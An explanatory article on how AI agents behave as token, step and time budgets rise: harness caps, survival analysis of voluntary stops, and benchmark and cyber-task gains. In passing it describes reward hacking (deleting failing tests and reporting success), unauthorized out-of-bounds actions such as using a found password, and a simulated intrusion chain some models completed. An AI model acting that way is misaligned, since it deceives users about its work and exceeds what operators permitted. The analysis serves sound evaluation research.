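# How AI agent behavior changes when token, step and time budgets are raised

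## What a budget limits in an AI agent, and what raising it could show

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a task, outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next one. This program, called the harness, supplies the tools, records what happens and enforces limits on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), steps, time or money. A run is one continuous attempt at one task, from the first prompt until the agent finishes or is cut off.

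Much of what researchers know about agents comes from runs under such limits. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes capped budgets as standard practice in evaluations. An agent that tries a few approaches and then stops may therefore be inclined to stop there, or it may have run out of budget. If the limits were raised, only an agent with that inclination would still stop at the same point.

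### One run, step by step

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a short run in the documentation of its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The harness sends the model a prompt containing this request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them, three fail, and the harness adds the output to the context, the text that the model receives at its next call. In the second step, the model reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth model call produces a brief report that the bug is fixed. The loop ends because that reply contains no tool call.

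The agent's last message doesn't have to report success. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent and notes that the last message may be a follow-up question for the user. An agent may also write that it could not proceed. Anthropic describes this as one of two typical reactions when the harness refuses a tool call; the other is to try a different approach. An agent makes a voluntary stop when it ends the run itself, whether by declaring the task finished, giving up or asking the user a question.

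A cap can instead lead to cap exhaustion, where the harness ends the run while the agent is still working. With a cap of two steps, the harness would have halted the auth.ts run after the model had read the files but before it edited anything. The user would have received an error code and no final message.

Benchmark scores often don't show which of these endings occurred. *Setting Limits*, a chapter in the manual for AISI's evaluation software Inspect, explains that a run that hits a limit produces no error. The software scores whatever output exists at that moment, nearly always as incorrect. An agent that gave up after ten minutes and one that the harness stopped mid-edit can both score zero.

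### What each kind of budget constrains

The effective size of a token budget depends on which tokens count toward it. In many agents, the harness resends the whole conversation at every model call, so the input grows with each step. Bolin acknowledges that the total amount of data sent over a conversation grows with the square of its length. If all tokens count, late steps use much more of the budget than early ones.

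Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide to a feature that shows the model a running token count, describes an agent that audits a code repository for security problems in three model calls. Anthropic's counter counts each piece of text once, for a total of 19,000 tokens. Adding up all the input and output of every call would give about 36,000, and counting only what the model wrote would give 15,000. AISI's software counts all tokens by default, but an evaluator can switch it to output tokens or to a weighted mix. Two experiments that both report a budget of a million tokens may therefore have allowed quite different amounts of work.

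A step is one pass through the agent's loop, made up of one model call and any tool calls that result. A cap on steps doesn't limit how much happens in each one. The model can reason at length before acting and make several tool calls at once, so a cap on steps is looser than a cap on tool calls. Anthropic and AISI both use "turn" to mean one model call, while Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. AISI's software can also cap messages. One model call often produces several messages, so a cap of 30 messages ends a run well before its thirtieth step.

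A time limit applies to the whole system, including the parts outside the model. One command that hangs can use up a fifteen-minute limit, so AISI suggests a separate timeout for each command. Its software can also measure working time, which excludes waits for a busy model server or for a person's approval. An agent on a slow connection completes fewer steps in the same time, regardless of how it tends to behave.

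A money budget is a token budget multiplied by prices, so when prices fall, the same budget buys more tokens. Spending can also exceed the cap. Anthropic's harness gets the cost of a response only after the response arrives, so the overshoot can equal the price of that response plus anything that helper agents spend before they stop. Operators set caps in large part to prevent runaway bills, a danger that the security foundation OWASP calls "unbounded consumption". OWASP moved it from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 list of risks in language-model applications, SC Media reported.

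### Settings that resemble a budget

Developers also offer a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a response. Anthropic's guide *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At lower effort, a Claude model thinks less about the same problem and makes fewer and terser tool calls. Anthropic adds that at the lowest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, during long agent tasks.

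Effort therefore changes how inclined the agent is to continue, while a cap changes only how far it can go. An experimenter who raises both at once cannot tell which one produced the longer runs. This is easy to do by accident because default effort differs between models. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, one level below earlier Opus models.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in a single call, input and output together. A run can use many times that amount in total, provided no single call exceeds it. When the conversation approaches the limit, most modern harnesses apply context compaction by replacing earlier parts of the run with a summary so that the agent can continue. Early versions of OpenAI's Codex required the user to trigger compaction with a command. Codex now does it automatically once the conversation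 passes a set length, according to Bolin.

Compaction loses information, which may include rules the user set. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive the summary, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again at every request. If a user writes "do not touch the live database" in the first message of a long run, that instruction may be gone from the agent's context by step 400. If the agent then alters the database, the larger budget contributed by letting the run last long enough for compaction to remove the instruction. The incident would not be evidence of a drive that the old cap had held back.

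### The cap and the stated budget

An agent can respond only to limits it knows about. The cap is the limit the harness enforces, whether or not the agent knows about it. The stated budget is the limit the agent is told it has. Either can exist without the other, and they can differ in size.

Many harnesses enforce a cap without telling the model how much of its budget remains. According to the documentation of Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, the model then keeps writing files and making tool calls until the run abruptly ends. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* addresses this with a line at the top of each message showing the remaining tokens, dollars and steps. Anthropic has a similar feature, a countdown that only the model can see.

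That countdown is only a stated budget. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may run past it to complete an action that would be awkward to interrupt. The hard limit is a separate setting that truncates the output of each call. The countdown can also mistakenly show the agent a larger remaining budget than the developer intended. After compaction, Anthropic's server does not retain how much the agent used earlier, so the countdown restarts from the full total unless the developer passes along the remaining amount.

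An experiment on restraint can raise a silent cap or the stated budget, and these are different changes. Raising a silent cap gives the agent more room but no new information. When the stated budget rises, the agent learns of the change and may read it as permission, or even as a hint about how much work the user expects.

### Satisficing and its look-alikes

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, by the economist Herbert Simon (1955), gives the standard account of stopping at "good enough". Simon objected to theories in which a person ranks every possible outcome and picks the best, because he saw no evidence that people do such calculations when facing complex choices. He proposed a much simpler payoff, V(s), which equals 1 if outcome s is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The chooser first looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie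 in that set, and stops searching after finding one.

Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory. The seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, which is one of Simon's replies to the objection that a rational seller would prefer the higher price.

In a companion paper of 1956, he examined the environments in which creatures choose, and wrote that creatures adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimize. Satisficing means accepting a result that meets a threshold instead of continuing to look for the best one. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, stresses how much the structure of the environment mattered to this theory.

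A satisficer can be hard to recognize from the outside. Suppose three agents each have to make a slow web page load in under 200 milliseconds, and all three runs end after twelve steps with a page that loads in 190.

- The satisficer stopped because 190 is under 200.
- The cost-weigher stopped because it expected the next step to save a millisecond or two, which was worth less than the tokens. It continues only while the expected gain from another step exceeds the cost of that step.
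- The maximizer wanted the fastest page it could get, and the harness cut it off at a cap of twelve steps.

Simon points out that a satisficer does not need to estimate the cost of further information, an estimate the cost-weigher relies on. The agents also respond to different changes. If the operator raises the cap to a hundred steps without telling the agent, only the maximizer goes on. If tokens become cheaper, or the harness announces a larger budget, the cost-weigher may go on as well. The satisficer resumes work when someone sets a stricter target, such as 100 milliseconds.

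We can learn almost nothing about the maximizer from its twelve steps. In a later essay, Simon defined substantively rational behavior as behavior that suits given goals within given constraints. He observed that this behavior depends on the actor only through its goals, and that the environment determines the rest. For such an agent, the cap is part of the environment, so changing the cap changes the agent's behavior even though its goals stay the same.

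A satisficer can also use a larger budget. If the page had still needed 240 milliseconds at step twelve, the satisficer would have kept working under the higher cap too. Simon's procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, so a satisficer with an impossible target could search until something external, such as the cap, stopped it. More work under a higher cap is a sign of maximizing only if the agent had already met its target.

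### Two readings of apparent restraint

One interpretation is that agents limit their own effort. They stop because they judge the work done, or because they see that doing more would be pointless or go beyond what the user asked for. Ordinary use gives this some support. Anthropic writes that without limits the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own, and considers that fine for well-defined tasks. If this interpretation is right, raising the cap on a task the agent can already complete should change little.

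The other reading is that agents look restrained because operators' harnesses stop them early, and that the restraint will disappear when the limits are removed. Anthropic also cautions that open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase" can run long, and AISI recommends limits because a model may get stuck on a task it can't realistically complete. SC Media described a simulation by the security company Forcepoint in which a research agent consulted a source that kept suggesting further topics. The agent made 500 tool calls and stopped only because the demonstration ended there. A version with a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic breaker made one call. But the source was an attacker's trap and the tool was simulated, so the case is weak evidence about agents whose inputs aren't malicious.

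Both readings can be true, each for different tasks, and telling them apart in data requires a statistical test of where runs end relative to the cap. Both also fail to distinguish how much an agent does from what it is willing to do, though "restraint" can mean either.

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture, belongs to the second group. In the auth.ts task, an agent would be reward hacking if it deleted the three failing tests and reported that all remaining tests pass. That takes one step, so no realistic cap would prevent it. An unauthorized action, one outside what the user or operator permitted, can be just as quick.

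Larger budgets nevertheless give such conduct more chances to occur. If an agent has a fixed probability p of taking a forbidden shortcut at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one shortcut in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, this probability is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, even though the agent's disposition is the same in both cases. An experiment shows that a larger budget changes an agent's conduct only if the rate per step changes, or if the agent does things late in long runs that it never does early on.

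How an evaluator spends the extra budget also matters. AISI distinguishes one long attempt from several shorter ones run in parallel. Ten runs of 100 steps give an agent ten fresh starts but never put it at step 900, after hundreds of failures, with the task unfinished. Only the single long run tests persistence, the tendency to keep working on a goal after failures or obstacles.

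## How to tell an agent that stopped from an agent that was cut off

An agent would stop on its own at some step T if nothing interrupted it, but the harness also sets a cap, B. The run ends at whichever comes first, so an observer sees only the smaller number. With a cap of 20 steps, if the agent stops at step 12, then T = 12. If the harness ends the run at step 20, we know only that T is greater than 20.

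Statisticians call the record of a cut-off run right-censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Dropping the cut-off runs leaves only those that stopped before the limit, which makes the agent seem to stop sooner than it does. Recording the limit of 20 as their stopping point causes the same error to a lesser degree.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

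Kaplan and Meier published the standard remedy in 1958. It estimates S(t), the share of runs that would still be going after step t if there were no cap. For each step i, let nᵢ be the number of runs still under way and dᵢ the number that stop voluntarily at that step. S(t) is the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all steps up to t. A run that the harness cuts off counts toward nᵢ until the cutoff and never counts toward dᵢ. *Too much information* (2022) applies the method to logic-solving programs that take too long to finish. According to the paper, if no runs are cut off, the estimate equals the observed share that lasted longer than t.

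Suppose an experimenter runs an agent on one task 100 times with a cap of 20 steps. The agent stops by itself in 20 runs and the harness cuts off the other 80, so S(20), the share of runs that would go past step 20, is 0.80. The experimenter then raises the cap to 40 without telling the agent and makes 100 new runs. Again 20 stop by step 20. Of the 80 that continue, 70 stop by themselves before the new cap and the harness cuts off 10, so S(40) is 0.80 × 10/80, or 0.10. The agent therefore stops by itself in most runs when it has 40 steps, even though the 20-step cap cut off 80% of runs.

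Now suppose the harness cuts off 75 of the 80 again. S(40) is then 0.80 × 75/80, or 0.75, and the cap still ends most of the runs. These two agents produced identical records under the 20-step cap.

The method is most useful when runs have different caps. If the experimenter pools all 200 runs from the first case, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share that would have kept going is still 10%. A raw count would put it at 45%, since 110 runs (55%) ended in a voluntary stop. That figure is too high because only 80 runs were still under observation after step 20, and 70 of those stopped.

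No estimate covers what an agent would do beyond the largest cap. In the second case, all 75 remaining runs might have stopped at step 41 if allowed to continue. Raising a cap can therefore show that an agent stops by itself, but not that it would never stop.

### When the estimate holds

The method assumes that the timing of a cut-off carries no information about when the agent would have stopped. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) accepts step limits as meeting this assumption because the harness fixes them in advance and applies them regardless of what the agent does. The paper excludes runs that ended because the software could not parse the model's output, which may happen more often in runs that are going badly.

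Some harnesses also try to detect when an agent is stuck. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a guard that ends a run when a separate model judges three consecutive answers to be equivalent. An agent that submits the same answer three times has arguably finished, so an analyst who treats this as an ordinary cut-off will overestimate how much work the agent had left. Limits can also come from outside the experiment. In *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, Amazon's service ended one model's sessions when they reached the service's own limit.

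A token cap can bias S(t) if the analyst measures T in steps. Wordy runs reach the cap at an earlier step than terse ones. If the wordy runs would also have lasted longest, the cap removes them from the sample early and S(t) comes out too low. Measuring T in the same unit as the cap avoids this.

The agent may also know about the cap. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) shows that the estimate then remains valid for that budget but doesn't carry over to another. An agent that believes it has five steps left may be more likely to stop at step 15 than one that believes it has fifty.

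Few published evaluations record enough for this kind of analysis. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not separate budget exhaustion from failure and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget. Without that separation, readers can't even count the cut-off runs, such as the 80 in the example above. Bouke coded about half of the evaluations without a second check, and a blind second reading of a sample matched the first only about three-quarters of the time on questions such as whether an evaluation separates exhaustion from failure. Counting the doubtful cases as not separating them would raise the 79 to 90, so the conclusion doesn't depend on those cases.

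### Survival analysis of agent runs

A few researchers have applied these tools to language-model agents. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) studied a delayed-gratification task in which an agent may claim a reward early or keep waiting. They timed the first claim and treated agents that never claimed within 20 steps as right-censored. In their companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), they recorded the minute at which an agent first announced that it was eating a marshmallow.

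Besides Kaplan-Meier curves, both studies modeled the hazard, the chance that the event happens at a given step if it has not happened yet. In the claim study, each step has its own baseline hazard, which each experimental condition raises or lowers. The same regression would suit an experiment on budgets. A silent cap can't influence the agent before it takes effect, so its coefficient should be zero, and the experimenter can use this to check the set-up. The coefficient on the stated budget would measure how much the agent adjusts its stopping to that budget. As Bouke points out, neither study treated the budget as the length of time over which an event can occur. Both also measured how long an agent waits, which may have little to do with how long it works.

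### What four hypotheses predict

An agent's runs may look moderate in length for at least four reasons. The agent may be pursuing its goal without limit until the cap stops it. It may tend to stop on its own. It may be fitting its work to the stated budget. Or its performance may degrade over time, so that its later steps achieve little whatever its goal is.

Bouke proposes an experiment that varies the budget and tests each size both with the budget hidden from the agent and with it disclosed. The table adds a condition in which the agent has already met its target. In the middle column, the real cap stays far above the stated budgets, so any change comes from what the agent believes about its budget.

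| Hypothesis | The cap rises silently | Only the stated budget rises | The target is already met and steps remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-pursuer that only the cap stops | Runs lengthen and mostly end at the new cap | Little change; runs still end at the real cap | The agent goes on improving the result |
| Agent with its own stopping habit | Most runs stop well before the new cap | Little change | The agent stops, perhaps after a check |
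| Agent that fits its work to the stated budget | Little change while the stated figure stays the same | Runs lengthen roughly in line with the new figure | The agent goes on until the stated budget runs low |
| Agent that degrades over time | Runs may lengthen, but late steps repeat or undo earlier work | Little change | If the agent goes on, the result stagnates or gets worse |

The middle column does not reliably distinguish a goal-pursuer from an agent that fits its work to the budget. A goal-pursuer that expects a hard cut-off at step 50 also has good reason to submit its best result by step 49. An evaluator can tell them apart by announcing a limit of 50 steps and then letting the agent continue past it, because only the goal-pursuer uses the extra steps.

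Lower success on longer tasks is also weak evidence that an agent gets worse during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success against task length in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was geometric decay, in which each added unit of length multiplies the success rate by the same factor. An agent with a constant chance of error per unit would produce the same curve. In the other eight combinations, success dropped suddenly past a threshold, and strong models were close to perfect up to that length. A sudden drop is better evidence that something changes during the run.

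### Persistence before and after the target

A long run on an unfinished task is not evidence that an agent is maximizing, because a satisficer also keeps working until its result meets the threshold.

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind. The task was to sort unread messages into folders in a given order. The agent made 29 tool calls and used all 15 of its allowed iterations. Partway through, it went back to listing messages and created a second set of the same folders, and in its final message it said it would search further. The simulated mailbox contributed to this by showing messages in their original state after the agent had moved them, so an agent trying only to sort the inbox could have behaved the same way.

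The informative part of a run begins once the result is good enough. Let M be the step at which the agent first meets its target, so that T − M is the number of further steps it chooses to take. The Kaplan-Meier method works as before, with steps counted from M. If the slow web page first loads in under 200 milliseconds at step 12, M is 12. T − M will then be a step or two for the satisficer and much larger for the maximizer.

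Pass/fail tasks cannot show this difference, because nothing scores higher than a pass. The harness may also end the run at step M, just when we would see whether the agent stops or continues. McFadyen and colleagues tested two conditions. In one, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved, so it did not know whether it had met the target. A prompt then invited it to refine that answer or try something different, so if the agent continued, it was doing what the prompt had suggested.

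A graded score is not enough to test whether an agent stops once its result is good enough. McFadyen and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical questions scored between 0 and 1, but when feedback was on, only a perfect 1.0 counted as correct, and no run achieved it. A useful test would need a stated threshold below the best possible result, a way for the agent to measure its own progress, and permission to stop. A request for "under 200 milliseconds" sets such a threshold, whereas an agent that keeps working after a request for "as fast as possible" is doing what the user asked. Steps spent checking the result shouldn't count as maximizing either, since a careful satisficer may run the measurement twice before reporting.

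### More steps mean more exposure

Longer runs also give an agent more chances to do something bad, such as taking an unauthorized action, even if its disposition hasn't changed. If each step independently has the same chance h of a bad action, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. For h = 0.001, that chance rises from 9.5% at 100 steps to 63% at 1,000.

To detect a real change in conduct, an experimenter has to compare the rate of bad actions per step early and late in the same runs, which takes a lot of data. Suppose 100 runs each supply 100 early steps and 100 late ones. If the early rate is h = 0.001 and the late rate is double that, the experimenter expects about ten bad actions in the early steps and twenty in the late ones. But if the rate stayed constant, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven in about one comparison in ten.

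An agent that stops by itself has fewer steps in which to take a bad action. Bouke's model accounts for this by allowing a run to end in more than one way at each step. If h is the chance of a bad action at a given step, s is the chance of a voluntary stop, and r = h + s is the total chance that the run ends at that step, then the chance of a bad action within n steps is (h/r) × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]. When the agent never stops voluntarily, r equals h and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

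With h = 0.001 and s = 0.009, the chance of a bad action is 6.3% under a cap of 100 steps and 10% under a cap of 1,000. Removing the cap would add almost no risk, because most runs end long before 1,000 steps. For the agent that never stops on its own, the same tenfold increase raised the chance from 9.5% to 63%. The risk added by a larger budget therefore depends heavily on T, even when h is the same.

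Bouke also splits h into two factors, the chance that the agent attempts something out of bounds and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. If an agent finds a working password at step 300, successful violations may jump even though the agent attempts them no more often than before. An evaluator who wants to measure how inclined the agent is to attempt violations has to count blocked attempts too, but only 23 of the 102 evaluations did so even partly.

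### Long runs are often the hard tasks

The pooled rate of bad actions per step can also change simply because the mix of tasks changes. For example, an agent might run equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant bad-action rate of 0.0005 per step on the easy ones and 0.002 on the hard ones. If every easy run finishes at step 100 and every hard run lasts to step 1,000, the pooled rate rises 60%, from 0.00125 over the first 100 steps to 0.002 afterwards, because only the hard tasks are left.

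In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks agents can complete by how long they take a human. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

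The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord measures time in the minutes a human would need for the task, and the event he models is failure at the task, so his measure differs from the T in this section.

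Ord revised this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The Weibull, a more flexible curve, has a parameter k that is below 1 if the hazard falls over time and above 1 if it rises. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, so Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

But a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord warned in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose half the tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per minute and half carry 1%. The average hazard is 5.5% in the first minute. After 20 minutes, most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and the average has dropped to about 2%. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind METR fits can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely they are measured.

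Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its runs at some task length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if every run has an independent 50% chance of success, but 50% of the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. How often the runs agree therefore shows how much of the variation in success comes from differences between tasks.

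In METR's records, Zhao found no model for which this method showed a declining hazard. In the older of two data releases, the evidence suggested a rising hazard for five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings assume that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and the data cannot confirm either assumption.

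An experiment on budgets should run every task several times under every cap and compare runs of the same task. Comparing long runs with short ones across a benchmark mostly measures the difference between hard and easy tasks.

### Old runs cut short, and fresh runs under a new limit

Rerunning every task at each budget takes a lot of compute, so researchers often take long runs and score them at earlier points. Singh and colleagues counted how many of the successful EmailBench runs had finished by each iteration. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62 of 69 had finished by the fifth iteration. They warn that their curves don't estimate performance under a smaller budget, which could change how the agent behaves, so a cap of five iterations might not preserve 90% of the successes.

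If the harness doesn't tell the agent its step limit, the first five steps of a fifteen-step run should look like a run capped at five, apart from any final answer that the harness requires at the end, so you can use them instead of running the agent again. If the harness does tell the agent its limit, the agent may choose a quicker approach or hand in a partial result, and only a fresh run with the lower limit will show that.

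McFadyen and colleagues also derive their curves of success against tokens from long runs. They credit each run with its best score from the moment it first reaches that score. A curve built this way can never fall, so it can't show the pattern that the degradation hypothesis predicts, in which an agent finds a good answer and then spoils it. When they scored the first or last answer instead in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

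### Harnesses that do not let the agent stop

If a harness responds to every attempted stop with another prompt, all runs end at the cap or at some automatic guard, and T is missing from the record. The runs look persistent even if the agent would have stopped earlier.

This can also happen by accident. Bouke cites an incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's report, the model then tried to give up seven more times. A table of final outcomes would list this agent as having kept going, even though the step-by-step log shows that it tried to stop much earlier. Bouke therefore proposes recording each attempt to stop and whether the harness honored it. The step of the first attempt is then the best available measure of T.

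## How task success changes as budgets rise

A low budget can make an agent look much less capable than it is on some tasks and hardly less capable on others. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Three of their five main benchmarks give the agent tools and a working environment: TerminalBench 2.0 (86 command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 problems from real software projects) and FrontierMath (12 problems in advanced mathematics). The other two, Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (100 difficult medical conversations), provide no tools, so the agent can only reason and answer.

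Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without, for nearly 24,000 runs. The caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens. The study also used runs AISI had already collected on two sets of cyber tasks, with caps of 50 million and 100 million tokens, which brought the number of models to 12.

The harness raised the cap, compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and accepted up to 999 answers per run. Every model in the main experiment ran at a high reasoning-effort setting throughout, so a change in that setting doesn't explain the gains from larger budgets.

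### Gains beyond the usual budgets

We can't measure what a larger budget adds without knowing the usual budget, and few evaluators publish it. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks and found no stated token limit in 42 and no stated step limit in 57.

TerminalBench usually limits time and SWE-Bench Pro usually limits steps, so the researchers converted these limits to tokens by counting how many their own agents had used by the point where the usual limit would have stopped them. On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 steps came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 steps to about 16 million. Token use grew 34-fold when the step limit grew fivefold, as one would expect when the harness resends an ever longer conversation.

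The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the upper end of the usual range to the study's cap. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain, with spread | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
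| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because its budget rose by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose nearly as fast as on FrontierMath, though a rate projected from such a small increase is rough. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving at the cap with and without feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 only without it, and Claude Opus 4.6 only with it. On HealthBench, all six models had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

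On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models is almost as large as the average gain. FrontierMath has only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is less than one and a half problems. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early there, while the later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the newer models' training data may have included some of these public problems.

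AISI's post *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger improvement on software tasks. Performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because the paper measures improvement from starting budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of the improvement has already happened.

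Which starting point is fairer depends on how much evaluators allow. TerminalBench's time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The paper's 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest limit, while the shortest corresponds to about 930,000 tokens. Most tasks have limits near the short end, so the post's 1 million is closer to what an agent usually gets.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. The estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 63 percentage points between the oldest and newest models on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench. However, AISI reports that newer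 models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Cyber tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier experiment with Irregular, a company that runs its own cyber evaluations. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

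AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles a little over four and a half times in that range, so each doubling adds an average of about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the agents' ability. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra budget than newer ones. AISI says it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

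A harder test is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that Folkerts and colleagues (2026) describe. The agent must complete a chain of 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine, to extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI found that no model completed the chain with a budget below 30 million tokens.

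Even with up to 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off at what McFadyen and colleagues interpret as the limit of its ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the chain in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The simulated network had no active defenses, and the agent started with access to it, so these results don't carry over directly to real targets.

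### Longer tasks need more tokens

Part of the reason that success rises so steadily is that longer tasks take more tokens. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, found the cheapest successful run for each, and compared its token count with the time a skilled human would need. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = a × hᵇ

Here h is the time the task takes a human, a is a constant, and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens if b is 0.7, and ten times as many if b is 1.

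Under this law, a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and each increase lets agents finish somewhat longer tasks. The pattern appears even in the runs that used the fewest tokens, so AISI argues that it comes mainly from the work the tasks require and not from wasteful agents. If so, an agent that runs for a long time on a long task may be doing only necessary work.

The exact slope is less certain. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. But if b is at most 1, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task, while the rule suggests closer to a thousand times. The law's slope may also be too shallow because the data leave out tasks that no agent solved. If some long tasks went unsolved because the token cap was too low, only the long tasks that needed fewer tokens remain in the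 sample.

### Time horizons depend on the budget

Evaluators often summarize an agent's ability as its 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes 80% of the time. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

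The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in this set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI. In the same post, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates are so high that horizons become "impossible to calculate". The later estimate uses a penalized fit, which gives a finite answer even when almost every run succeeds, so the choice of penalty may have influenced the result.

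Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so the two-hour figure is not a hard boundary. The comparison does show that a published horizon has little meaning unless its budget is reported with it.

Larger budgets also make progress look faster. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that seemed to double every eight months under the small budget would double every five months under the large one.

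These agents must have had limits other than tokens, such as missing skills or errors they failed to correct. If tokens had been the only limit, the twentyfold increase in budget would, under the power law, have made the longest feasible task 20 times longer with b = 1 and about 70 times longer with b = 0.7. The estimated horizons grew only six- or sevenfold.

### More answers, with and without feedback

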